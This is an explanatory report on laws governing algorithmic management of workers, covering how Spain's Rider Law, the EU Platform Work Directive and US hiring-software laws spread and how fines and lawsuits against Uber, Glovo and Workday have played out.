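# Laws on algorithmic management at work: how they spread and how they have been enforced

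## What do these laws regulate, and what would count as compliance?

Algorithmic management is the use of software for tasks that managers used to do, namely recruiting workers, assigning work, monitoring, rating, setting pay, disciplining and dismissing. Ride-hailing and food-delivery apps made it familiar, since their drivers and couriers may never deal with a human supervisor. Banks, transport firms and other conventional employers now use it too. Some of the software uses artificial intelligence (AI), but much of it is simpler, such as a program that assigns shifts or a formula that turns customer ratings into a score.

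Since 2020 governments have begun to regulate algorithmic management. Spain's Rider Law of 2021 presumes that delivery riders are employees. Italy has required employers since 2022 to tell workers about automated systems, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring software. The European Union (EU) adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to transpose it into national law. Several American states have also passed laws. People disagree about what these laws have achieved, partly because they measure it differently.

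### A courier and a job applicant

Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, a set of interviews with platform workers from May 2026, includes an account from Arjun (a pseudonym), who delivers orders for an app in Edinburgh. He said that if he turns down an order at £3, the rider standing next to him may get it for £3.50 or £4. The app may price the two riders differently, which the law professor Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination, or it may raise the price of any order that someone refuses. Riders cannot tell which is happening, and that is a good part of the case for making companies explain their systems.

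Arjun isn't paid for the wait between orders, so three or four hours on the street feel to him like two. Other workers told Human Rights Watch that waiting took up 30 to 50 percent of their time. The platforms record how fast a worker accepts, how long each job takes and how customers rate it, and workers who decline too often may stop getting offers. The last decision in the chain is deactivation, which means closing or suspending an account. Susan, a driver in Nairobi, described suspensions that lasted 24 hours at first, then three days, then longer. In Italy, Foodinho, a company in the Glovo delivery group, sent couriers standardised messages when it blocked them, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

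Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through systems that run on software from Workday, a large human-resources company, and was rejected every time, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). ASE, an American employers' association, reports his claim that some of the rejections came at one or two in the morning. Screening software typically compares a CV with the vacancy and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter may then look only at the names near the top. Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued Workday in 2023 under federal laws against discrimination by race, disability and age.

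In 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. The practice they had in common was the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as quoted in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, but the court did not accept this as a reason to keep the cases apart. Workday also argued, HR Dive reported, that job applicants cannot use the age law to challenge a neutral practice with unequal effects. On 22 June 2026 the judge declined to dismiss the central claims, and on 6 July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The June decision is not a ruling on the merits, as lawyers at Duane Morris point out, and no court has yet established what the software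 did with Mobley's applications.

### How common these systems are

The highest estimates of how common algorithmic management is come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries by the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It counted any firm with at least one of 15 kinds of tool, from shift scheduling to performance leaderboards. By that definition, 90% of American firms use algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition.

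The differences in what firms do with the tools are larger. Among the American firms, 67% use software that sanctions poor performance, compared with 4% of the European ones, according to the detailed survey results reported in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026). For software that monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails, the figures are 55% and 6%. Stan attributes the gap to the law. The OECD is more cautious and lists regulation alongside other factors, namely the attitudes of firms and workers and the strength of social dialogue (talks between employers and unions). A single survey from the summer of 2024 cannot separate these causes.

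Surveys of workers give much lower numbers. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, surveyed more than 70,000 workers, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Its report, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), found that software automatically sets the shifts of 24% of EU workers and allocates tasks to 21%. Simple monitoring is more common, with 37% having their hours tracked automatically. Only 2% work under strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management. The newest EU figures are in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. In that report, 19% of employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their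 working hours.

These counts differ largely because of how they were made. A firm counts as a user if one team has one tool, but a worker counts only if the tool affects them and they know it. Wording probably matters too, since two surveys taken at about the same time put automated scheduling at 24% and 10%. Some headline figures also cover more than algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 Eurobarometer poll in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms used "AI or algorithmic management", a category that could include a firm whose staff only use a chatbot to draft letters.

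The data mostly leave out job applicants like Mobley. None of the OECD's 15 uses concerns recruitment, and a survey of workers does not reach applicants rejected by software. A study for the European Commission did include recruitment, and estimated that a quarter of European workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers used to make, according to Euronews (2025).

### The types of legal duty

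Most of these laws combine disclosure duties with substantive rules. A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the worker, a union or the public about its automated system. A substantive rule requires a particular outcome, such as employee status or a minimum rate of pay.

| Duty | What the company must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee status | Treat workers as employees unless it proves that they are self-employed | Labour inspectorate, social security authority, courts |
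| Information to the individual | Tell the worker or applicant that a system is in use and how it judges people | Data-protection authority; in some countries the labour inspectorate; the person, in court |
| Information to worker representatives | Inform, and sometimes consult, a union or works council about the system | The union or works council, usually through a court; in some countries the inspectorate |
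| Published audit | Have an independent auditor test the tool, and post the results | A city agency, in New York |
| Human review | Have a person take or re-examine the decision | Data-protection authority, courts |
| Ban | Stop a practice altogether, such as discriminatory screening | Courts, data-protection and equality authorities |
| Pay floor | Pay at least a fixed rate | City or state labour agency, courts |

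Employee status rules need not mention software. Under a presumption of employment, a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The Directive applies this presumption where a platform controls the work, and the Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Directive would not help Arjun, because Scotland is outside the EU. For a courier like him in an EU country, employee status could matter more than any notice about an algorithm, because it brings a minimum wage and sick pay.

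A union, or a works council (a body that employees elect and that has legal rights to information and consultation), can learn more from disclosure than a single worker can, because it can compare many cases. A notice could tell Mobley that a program had scored him, but he would still have only his own case to judge it by. With the records of both Edinburgh riders, a union or works council could find out whether the app really offered them different prices. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that even this falls short, because workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence over it. They think collective bargaining should cover the system's introduction and design. Some American unions have bargained for such clauses, and Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed unionised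 workers about their experience with them.

A bias audit, which tests whether a tool selects or scores groups at different rates, comes closest to addressing Mobley's complaint. But group rates cannot show why a particular applicant was rejected.

Definitions matter most for the duty of human review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The Dutch data-protection authority applied that rule in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French authority, which worked on the case, explains that the fine was for deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings with no human involved. However, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most current applications assist human managers rather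 than fully automate their decisions. Such a system may fall outside the rule even if the manager approves every recommendation, depending on how closely a court examines what the manager does. For platforms, the Directive addresses part of this problem by requiring that humans make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone.

Bans and pay floors leave less room for argument over paperwork. Mobley's lawsuit relies on the long-standing ban on discrimination in hiring, so it needs no special law on algorithms. The effect of a pay floor for couriers depends heavily on which working time it covers. If couriers spend up to half of a shift waiting, a minimum rate for delivery time alone could leave them with as little as half that rate per hour of the shift.

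Each duty also excludes some systems. The EU's AI Act classes certain employment systems as high-risk and requires oversight and transparency for them, but the OECD notes that many algorithmic management tools contain no AI and so fall outside the Act. The GDPR covers personal data whatever the technology, but Aloisi and De Stefano argue that a company can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

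### Four measures of an enforcement record

These laws can be judged by how many firms disclose, how many breaches an authority detects, what sanctions it imposes and collects, and whether companies treat workers differently afterwards. Arguments over whether a law "works" often fail to separate these measures, but a law can do well on one and badly on the rest.

Disclosure is the easiest form of compliance to count, but also the easiest to misread. Fifty published notices would suggest high compliance if the law covered sixty firms and very low compliance if it covered six thousand, and often nobody knows how many firms are covered. Where the employer decides whether the law covers its software, a missing notice does not prove a breach, a situation researchers call null compliance. The content of a notice also matters. Foodinho sent standardised messages to the couriers it blocked, and the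 Italian data-protection authority treated those messages as part of the problem.

The number of breaches detected depends on who is looking for them. The Uber case began in 2020 with a collective complaint to CNIL from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Without an organisation to bring those drivers together, regulators might have recorded no breaches while the deactivations continued. In a Human Rights Watch survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Those cleared number only about twenty, but regulators' statistics seldom include such mistakes.

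Sanctions attract the most attention. The three fines on Uber that followed the French complaint total about €1.125 billion: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU, and €825 million in 2026. About a quarter of that total is for data transfers, which have nothing to do with how software managed drivers. The total also includes fines that Uber may not have paid. Uber is contesting the newest one, and three earlier Dutch fines on the company also remained unresolved in August 2026, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The roughly €450 million that Spanish authorities are seeking from Glovo includes social security contributions as well as fines.

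A large fine can also come long after the conduct it punishes. The Dutch authority dated Uber's violations to 2018 to 2022. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said it had discontinued the policies years earlier and now has people review such decisions. If so, drivers' treatment improved well before the fine, perhaps because of the investigation. In Italy, Foodinho was fined for similar breaches in 2021 but continued several of the practices. Its second fine, in 2024, was €5 million, or less than €143 for each of the more than 35,000 couriers whose data it had misused.

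The fourth measure separates real change from paper compliance, which means producing the document a law requires without treating workers any differently. Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm already had at least one safeguard, most often a set of guidelines. Yet nearly two-thirds of the managers who use the tools had at least one concern about them, most often that it was unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision. The OECD says researchers still need to find out how well the safeguards work.

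For couriers, the evidence of real change would be their hourly earnings with waiting time counted, the number of offers they get after refusing one, and the share of deactivations that human reviewers overturn. For job applicants, it would be selection rates for comparable candidates before and after an audit. Companies hold nearly all of these records, and few of the laws require them to publish any.

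## How did the rules spread from one jurisdiction to another?

Laws on algorithmic management developed separately in Europe and the United States. In Europe they grew out of lawsuits over whether couriers were employees. Spain wrote its courts' rulings into law in 2021, and the European Commission drew on similar rulings when it proposed the Platform Work Directive later that year. The American laws started with hiring software. Illinois regulated the use of AI to analyse video interviews in 2019, New York City passed its law on auditing hiring software in 2021, and some state laws have since used parts of it.

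Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another diffusion. A government may learn from the results of a foreign law, compete with its neighbours to attract companies, imitate a law that has become fashionable, or adopt one because a higher authority requires it. Similar laws in successive years do not prove diffusion, because two governments can react to the same technology independently. Preambles, impact assessments, legislative records, shared wording and sponsors' accounts of where they got the idea are better evidence.

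| Year | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Spanish inspectors classify Deliveroo and Glovo couriers as workers (January and February). France's highest court rules for a Take Eat Easy courier (November). | |
| 2019 | Italy gives self-employed delivery riders minimum rights (November). | Illinois enacts its video interview law (9 August). |
| 2020 | Spain's Supreme Court rules against Glovo (25 September). | The Illinois law takes effect (1 January). A New York City council member introduces a bill on hiring tools (27 February). |
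| 2021 | Spain issues the Rider Law (11 May). The Commission proposes the Directive (9 December). | New York's council passes Local Law 144 (10 November). |
| 2022 | Italy requires employers to tell workers about automated systems. | |
| 2023 | Belgium introduces a presumption of employment. Negotiators agree on the Directive (13 December), but the deal fails in the Council (22 December). | Local Law 144 takes effect (July). |
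| 2024 | Governments block a weaker text (16 February), then approve the Directive (11 March). | |
| 2026 | The deadline for national laws under the Directive passes (2 December). | Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment takes effect (1 January). By August Connecticut has a law that will apply from October 2027. |

New York's law and the Commission's proposal came a month apart but have little else in common. New York's law covers hiring and promotion at ordinary employers, while the proposal dealt with platforms.

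### Spain turns court rulings into statute

In early 2018, before the courts acted, Spain's labour inspectorate decided that Deliveroo's couriers, and then Glovo's, were workers. It charged both companies social security contributions retroactively, according to an annex to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021). Judges then disagreed for two years. Madrid's social court put one Glovo courier in an intermediate category of self-employment in September 2018 and found another to be an employee in April 2019. The Supreme Court settled the matter in September 2020, ruling that a Glovo courier was an employee.

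A month later the government opened talks with two union federations and two employers' federations. They reached an agreement on 10 March 2021, and the government issued it as a decree-law in May. This is the best-documented link in the European line, because the government wrote in the preamble to *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021) that the new clause moves the Supreme Court's case law into statute, and it credited the labour inspectorate with starting many of the cases.

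The decree-law also gave works councils a right to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The Supreme Court case was about employment status, so the ruling does not explain this right. The government attributed it to a concern, shared with the unions and employers in the talks, that algorithms were changing working conditions outside the usual channels of worker participation.

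Campaigners give a different account. *Spain’s New ‘Rider Law’ Could Change the Gig Work Game* (2021), published in the British socialist magazine Tribune, credits more than four years of organising by riders. The two accounts are compatible, since unions signed the agreement that became the law. But campaigners wanted to end false self-employment everywhere, and the presumption of employment covers only delivery work, so drivers, cleaners and other platform workers gained nothing from it.

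Court rulings did not have this effect everywhere. France's highest court ruled for a Take Eat Easy courier in November 2018 and for an Uber driver in March 2020, yet French legislators kept platform workers self-employed. A 2016 law had given them accident insurance and the right to form a union, and a 2019 law let platforms write voluntary charters of rights. In June 2021, a month after Spain acted, Greece passed a law that in effect presumes platform workers to be self-employed, though it lets them unionise and strike. Italy's 2019 law also left riders self-employed but barred companies from paying them solely per delivery. The legal article *Platform Work in the EU* describes a "flood of litigation" while legislation lagged behind. Governments facing much the same lawsuits passed different laws, which suggests that Spain's law owed at least as much to its government and the negotiated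 agreement as to the ruling.

### What the Commission took from national law

The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, documented its debt to the courts. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* (2021), it counted more than 100 court decisions and 15 administrative decisions on the status of platform workers, most of them in favour of treating the workers as employees. It wrote that the criteria for its presumption of employment should be "inspired by Union and national case law". Under the proposal, the presumption applied if a platform did at least two of five things, according to Linklaters' *New proposed EU rules on platform work*, a law firm's briefing:

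- set the worker's pay or an upper limit for it;
- imposed binding rules on appearance, conduct towards customers or how to do the work;
- supervised the work or checked its quality, including by electronic means;
- restricted the worker's freedom to organise the work, for example to choose hours, refuse tasks or send a substitute;
- restricted the worker's ability to build up clients or work for someone else.

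These criteria fit app-based management fairly well. The Commission counted restrictions imposed through "a system of sanctions" as control, so an app that sent fewer offers to couriers who refused orders would probably have met the criterion about refusing tasks. A platform that also fixed the price of each delivery would have met a second criterion.

The Rider Law had a smaller role. In the impact assessment, the European Commission named it as the only national law in the EU that specifically addressed algorithmic management in platform work. It also cited Deliveroo's announcement, after the law, that it planned to leave Spain as an example of platforms quitting strict markets and staying in lax ones. The Commission used this to argue for common rules, because governments that fear losing a platform may compete to offer it the easiest terms.

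The Commission could not have learned much from the Rider Law's results, however, because the law had been in force for less than four months and, according to the impact assessment, no data existed on how any of the national laws worked in practice. The European Training Foundation (2024), an EU agency, notes that the Directive "later adopted" an approach like Spain's, but this shows little more than the order of events. The drafting also differs, as Spain's presumption has no list of criteria and applies wherever a company organises, directs and controls delivery work through algorithmic management.

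The Commission relied mainly on the GDPR for the rules on algorithms. It presented the duties of transparency and human review as more specific versions of existing data-protection rights, and added a role for worker representatives and labour inspectorates, which the GDPR does not provide. It also noted a gap in the EU's 2019 directive on transparent working conditions, which requires employers to tell workers about their basic terms of work but not about algorithms.

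When Italy implemented the 2019 directive in 2022, it added a duty to disclose automated systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal came earlier, so it could not have been modelled on the Italian duty. The proposal may have influenced Italy, since it already contained a similar duty to inform platform workers, but the dates alone do not show that Italy's drafters used it.

### How the Directive lost its criteria

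The Commission estimated that under its proposal between 1.72 million and 4.1 million people would become employees and platforms might pay up to €4.5 billion more a year. Most of the platforms it consulted opposed a presumption of employment, and some online platforms said they would consider leaving the EU. Just Eat Takeaway and Wolt, two food-delivery companies, were exceptions. Employers' organisations accepted that there were problems but wanted national governments to deal with them. Unions wanted a presumption but disagreed on whether it should cover every platform or only work such as delivery and ride-hailing. The Commission chose to apply it to any platform that controls the work.

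The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must both approve a directive. In the Council, the governments in favour must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so a large country that abstains hurts a proposal as much as one that votes against it. Germany therefore had considerable power over the Directive even though it never voted against it.

Germany abstained in every Council vote on the Directive from the start of the talks in January 2022, according to Brave New Europe, a news and comment site. The Social Democrats, the party of labour minister Hubert Heil, and the Greens backed the Directive in the European Parliament. Their coalition partner, the liberal FDP, blocked a German position, according to a report in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* cited by the site. Economic interest may also have mattered, since Germany is home to the platform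 companies Delivery Hero and Free Now. France openly opposed the Directive on different grounds, even though its highest court had twice ruled for platform workers.

EU governments agreed on a common position on 12 June 2023 and then negotiated with the Parliament, according to the International Organisation of Employers' bulletin *EU*. On 13 December the negotiators reached a deal that kept the Commission's threshold, under which meeting two of five indicators triggered the presumption of employment. Twelve member states refused the terms, according to DLA Piper's *Progress on Platform Work Directive stalls*. On 22 December Spain, which had pioneered the presumption at home and chaired the Council at the time, concluded that it had no majority for the deal.

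Belgium took over the chair in January. The text it proposed on 8 February 2024 dropped the EU-wide list of criteria, as Maastricht University's *Challenges and Uncertainties Surrounding the Platform Work Directive* (2024) explains. This text also failed at first. On 16 February Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained and France refused its support, which was enough to block it, according to Liboreiro (2024), in *EU deal on platform workers falls apart again*. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *800 days later, Member States Slam Door Shut on Platform Work Directive* (2024) puts most of the blame on France.

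Giving up the criteria won the Directive's supporters more votes. Twelve governments had withheld their support in December, but only four did so in February. On 11 March 2024 Greece and Estonia also backed the Directive, and 25 of the 27 governments approved it. Of the EU's two largest countries, France voted against and Germany abstained again, according to Table.Media's *Platform work* (2024).

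Under the final text, the presumption applies where there are "facts indicating direction and control" under national law, collective agreements or practice, as quoted by the Labour Law Research Network. Witzak (2026) points out in *A window of opportunity at risk* that this leaves member states to define when a platform counts as an employer. Couriers doing the same job for the same app may now face different tests in different countries, which undercuts the Commission's original aim of preventing platforms from playing one country off against another. The open wording also brought the Directive closer to Spain's law than the Commission's draft had been, but this resulted from a failed compromise rather than imitation.

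The negotiators weakened parts of the 2021 proposal, but the final Directive still puts the burden of proof on the platform. The proposal gave workers a right to a written explanation of a suspension and a review if they asked for one. The Directive goes further by requiring a human to make the decision to suspend.

After the vote, the debate moved to the national capitals. ETUC (2026), the European confederation of trade unions, published a guide to help its members answer platforms that it accused of trying to "dilute, delay or distort" the Directive. Because the guide is a campaign document from one side of the dispute, it is better evidence that unions expected further lobbying than of what the lobbying achieved. Witzak argues that the debate in Germany has narrowed to the definition of control, which the Council left open.

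The EU channel differs from all the others because member states must adopt the Directive's minimum rules. It reaches countries that never wanted a presumption of employment, including France, and it has changed the plans of Spain, which went first. In August 2026 Spain opened a consultation on extending its rules from delivery to platform work in general (Garcia, 2026, *Public consultation on the transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*). Its government also wants to match a new convention from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Spain's law on delivery riders already reached beyond delivery platforms by requiring any employer to inform works councils about algorithms. A Spanish lawyer quoted in *EU Platform Work Directive* (Parekh and Bell) expects platform rules to keep leading to wider regulation.

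### Illinois passes the first law on AI in hiring

The American laws began in Illinois, and the idea did not come from another jurisdiction. TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing* reports that Jaime Andrade, a Democrat in the Illinois House, learned in a data analytics class at DePaul University that employers were using software to judge job applicants' facial expressions. He concluded that applicants had a right to know, and in February 2019 he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act.

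Andrade's bill required employers to notify applicants in writing that AI might analyse their interview, explain how it worked and get their written consent. They also had to delete the videos within 30 days of the end of the hiring process. The bill passed the House by 101 votes to 3, but one of the opponents, Mary Flowers, made an objection that would come up again in New York. She thought the bill would in effect permit employers to keep using a tool that might discriminate as long as they obtained consent, giving them "a way out". Andrade replied that firms were already using the technology to make hiring decisions.

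The Illinois Chamber of Commerce then asked for changes, and the Senate made them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019) records that notice and consent no longer had to be in writing and that employers had to destroy a video only if the applicant asked. A lobbyist for the Chamber explained that employers wanted to keep the recordings to improve their software. One change made the bill stricter by requiring the notice to cover analysis of the whole interview, not only facial expressions. The Senate passed the amended bill 58 to 0, and the House accepted it 115 to 0. HireVue, a leading seller of such software, told TechTarget that it supported the law, which may indicate that the law posed little threat to the business.

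### New York's bill and its doubtful ancestry

Lawyers told TechTarget in 2019 that the Illinois law would have a national impact, and one said that progressive states in particular were looking to Illinois to lead. Their prediction seemed right within two months of the law taking effect. On 27 February 2020, a bill was introduced in the New York City Council that would require employers to tell applicants about automated hiring tools. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) discussed it alongside the Illinois law the same day.

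A journalist made that comparison, and there is better evidence that the New York bill had a local origin. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law, describes council member Laurie Cumbo's bill as part of a shift in 2020, when earlier efforts to regulate algorithms turned to commercial products that affect civil rights. New York had already set up a task force on automated decision systems, and civil-rights groups in the debate over Cumbo's bill cited a critical "shadow report" on that task force, published in December 2019. The bill's central requirement was a yearly test for bias, which was absent from Andrade's Illinois act, a law based on notice and consent. The bill's drafters probably knew something of the Illinois law, but the bill does not look like a copy.

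As introduced, New York's version regulated the sale of hiring tools and made technology companies carry out the audits, according to the lawyers Moss and Martinez. The final law instead made the employers that use the tools responsible for the audits. This probably made enforcement harder, because a regulator can list software vendors but cannot easily see which employers use a covered tool. Under the final law, employers also largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

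Civil-rights groups had asked for a stronger law from the beginning. In November 2020 the NYCLU (2020), the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, told the council that the bill would "give cover to vendors" who sold discriminatory systems. Flowers had raised a similar objection in Illinois. The same month, twelve organisations, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the National Employment Law Project, told the bill's sponsor in a letter published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2020) that they would not support the bill as drafted. New York's law was under pressure both from groups that thought it too weak and from those it would regulate, so the European pattern of unions against platforms does not describe it well.

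The New York City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned, according to the certificate at the end of *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). It was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but applied only from July 2023, after two rounds of rule-making and two postponements by the city's consumer and worker protection agency.

### What the states copied from New York

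Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which will apply to employers from 1 October 2027, is the clearest case of borrowing among the later American laws. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes its framework as "derived from laws such as New York's LL 144". Cunningham and Witt are practising lawyers who did not sponsor the bill, but its wording supports their description. Connecticut uses New York's term, "automated employment decision tool", and, like New York, tests whether the tool's output plays a substantial part in the decision.

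Connecticut borrowed only the definition and the notice requirement from New York's law. It does not require a bias audit, which was the most distinctive part of that law. An employer that tests its tools anyway can offer the results as evidence in its defence if someone accuses it of discrimination.

Illinois also returned to the subject, this time with a substantive rule that goes well beyond the video interview law. Since 1 January 2026, its civil-rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees when they use AI for covered decisions. The state has not settled what the notice must contain, and by mid-June 2026 it had postponed the rules. Connecticut also amended its civil-rights law, to make clear that an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software.

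Connecticut's legislators also considered going further than New York. Under earlier versions of the bill, people would have been told about a right to opt out of the processing of their data, and employers would have had to state the core reasons for an unfavourable decision. Before the bill passed, the legislators removed the duty to state reasons, which might have been the most useful duty in any of these laws for a rejected applicant like Derek Mobley.

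## What did Spain's Rider Law change?

The Rider Law added two short provisions to the Workers' Statute, Spain's main employment law. One presumes that delivery riders are employees, and the other, Article 64.4.d, gives works councils a right to information about algorithms. The labour inspectorate is responsible for enforcing both. The presumption has led to large fines, a criminal case and, almost four years after the law took effect, employment contracts at Spain's largest delivery platform. The effects of Article 64.4.d are much harder to see, partly because a company can ignore it without anyone outside noticing.

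### The ruling behind the presumption

Spanish law treats people as employees if they work on someone else's account and under someone else's direction. Glovo, a Barcelona delivery company, argued before the Supreme Court that its couriers did neither. It said it was an intermediary between customers and independent couriers, who chose their own hours, could refuse orders and used their own phones and motorbikes.

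In its ruling of 25 September 2020, the court looked at what happened to couriers who used these freedoms. Glovo scored each courier and gave those with higher scores first access to orders. Couriers who booked a time slot and then were not available lost 0.3 points out of a maximum of five. They were free to stay at home, but doing so could reduce the work they got later. The court also concluded that the platform was the essential asset of the business, and that the phone and motorbike were secondary.

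The judges built on a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that employees need not be completely subordinate to a company, as long as they work inside its "governing, organising and disciplinary circle". Parliament quoted this passage in the preamble to *Ley 12/2021, de 28 de septiembre* (BOE, 2021), which replaced the government's decree-law from a few months earlier.

Under the presumption, the platform's control over delivery work may be direct, indirect or implicit. Indirect and implicit control matter most for app work. The legislators explained that the law covers riders whose freedom is only apparent, because using it affects whether they keep the job, how much work they get or their other conditions. For example, a courier may be free to refuse any order but get fewer offers after doing so.

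Glovo nevertheless kept its riders self-employed and defended that choice for more than three years.

### How the platforms responded

The law took effect on 12 August 2021. Three days earlier, Uber Eats had announced that it would subcontract deliveries to outside fleets, according to a chronology in infoLibre's *Cinco años de la 'ley rider' que nació para ordenar el trabajo* (2026). Deliveroo consulted its staff, announced on 18 November that it was leaving Spain and stopped deliveries on 29 November. Just Eat instead signed a collective agreement in December with CCOO and UGT, Spain's two largest union federations. Glovo also stayed, and EUobserver's *EU gig-workers still exploited, despite landmark laws* describes it as by far the largest of the three main platforms still in the country.

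When Deliveroo left Spain, its riders there lost their work with the company. The exit is weak evidence about the total number of delivery jobs, though, because Deliveroo's customers could switch to three other apps.

Platforms can also respond to the law by subcontracting. Riders then get an employment contract, with a wage and social security, from a logistics company rather than from the platform whose software assigns their orders. Uber Eats did not move all its riders to such companies, and in 2025 it was still using self-employed riders.

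In October 2026 CCOO and UGT reached an agreement with Uber Eats that should end this. Within a year, 4,300 riders will move to two subcontractors, Quinde Crew and Closer Logistics, which already employ more than 4,000 people, according to Quintanilla's *Los sindicatos y Uber Eats sellan un acuerdo que contiene subidas salariales* (2026). The agreement also provides for pay rises, checks on working hours and monitoring of conditions. The unions still want a full collective agreement and have called for urgent talks on one, according to El Español's *CCOO y UGT acuerdan mejoras laborales para más de 8.000 'riders'* (2026). If the companies keep to the timetable, Uber Eats will complete the arrangement about six years after announcing it in August 2021.

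### Fines and claims against Glovo

About a year after the law passed, labour minister Yolanda Díaz announced a fine of nearly €79 million on Glovo. Spain in English's *Spain fines the food delivery firm Glovo €79 million* reports that the fine covered some 10,000 riders whom Glovo should have hired as staff, or roughly €7,900 each. Fines of this kind grow with the number of workers, so a large platform that keeps all its riders self-employed risks a larger fine than a small one.

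Besides any fines, companies can owe social security contributions. When inspectors conclude that riders are employees, the social security authority can register them as employees without the company's consent and claim the contributions it should have paid. Glovo has contested such decisions in court. In August 2026 the high court of the Murcia region upheld the registration of 140 Glovo riders, according to LegalToday's *El TSJ de Murcia confirma las altas en la Seguridad Social* (2026). Glovo had already switched to employing its riders by then, which shows how slowly this route works.

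The authorities' claims total €450 million, according to the business newspaper El Cronista, but Spain has not collected that amount. Delivery Hero, Glovo's German owner, estimates its risk at between €520 million and €860 million, including surcharges and value-added tax.

Delivery Hero has said it would give Glovo more money if the payments exceeded what the Spanish business could afford. But El Español reports that Uber is buying Delivery Hero for €12.9 billion and leaving out the Spanish market. Competition law could explain the exclusion, because Uber Eats and Glovo compete in Spain, but so could Glovo's debts to the state. Either way, it is uncertain who would support the Spanish business financially once the court cases end.

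In 2025 inspectors across Spain moved more than 47,000 falsely self-employed workers into regular employment, over six times as many as the year before, and proposed €858 million in fines, according to Europa Press' *La Inspección de Trabajo propuso multas por valor de 858 millones* (2026). Glovo completed its switch that year, which may explain part of the increase. However, the figures cover the whole economy, and employers can still contest the proposed fines.

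### The criminal case and Glovo's change of model

Glovo kept its model after the 2022 fine. In December 2024, the day before its chief executive, Óscar Pierre, was due to testify before an investigating court in Barcelona, he announced that the company would employ its riders. The court had summoned him after a complaint by prosecutors. According to Libre Mercado's *El jefe de Glovo, a un paso de ser juzgado* (2026), Pierre said he wanted to guarantee "social peace" in the company and maintained that the old system was also legal.

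The timing suggests that the prospect of a personal conviction influenced Glovo more than the fines, which it had already faced for two years. Spain had also added an offence to its criminal code that allows prison sentences for people who fraudulently hire workers outside an employment contract. But other pressures peaked at the same time. The claims for back contributions kept growing, and the EU had just adopted the Platform Work Directive, which would have made the self-employed model harder to defend anyway. Meseguer Gancedo, Briales Canseco and Ramírez Melgarejo (2026), in *The social construction of competitive advantage in platform capitalism*, place the change at the end of a decade of labour, political, legal and media conflict, and call Glovo's model from 2015 to 2024 "free flexploitation".

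The criminal case continued after the switch. Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026) reported that Pierre's lawyers asked the court to drop it in July 2026, accusing the labour inspectorate of bias and possible ulterior motives. In September the judge closed the investigation and gave the parties ten days to make submissions before sending the case to trial for an alleged offence against workers' rights. The judge decided there were enough grounds for a trial, but Pierre has not been convicted.

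The dispute is about whether Glovo had changed its relationship with riders since the Supreme Court's ruling. After that ruling and others like it, the authorities asked Glovo to show that it had recognised the riders as employees. Glovo replied that the original relationship no longer existed at the time of the request. The judge treated this as an evasion and called it an "unquestionable reality" that the riders went on delivering in the same conditions as before.

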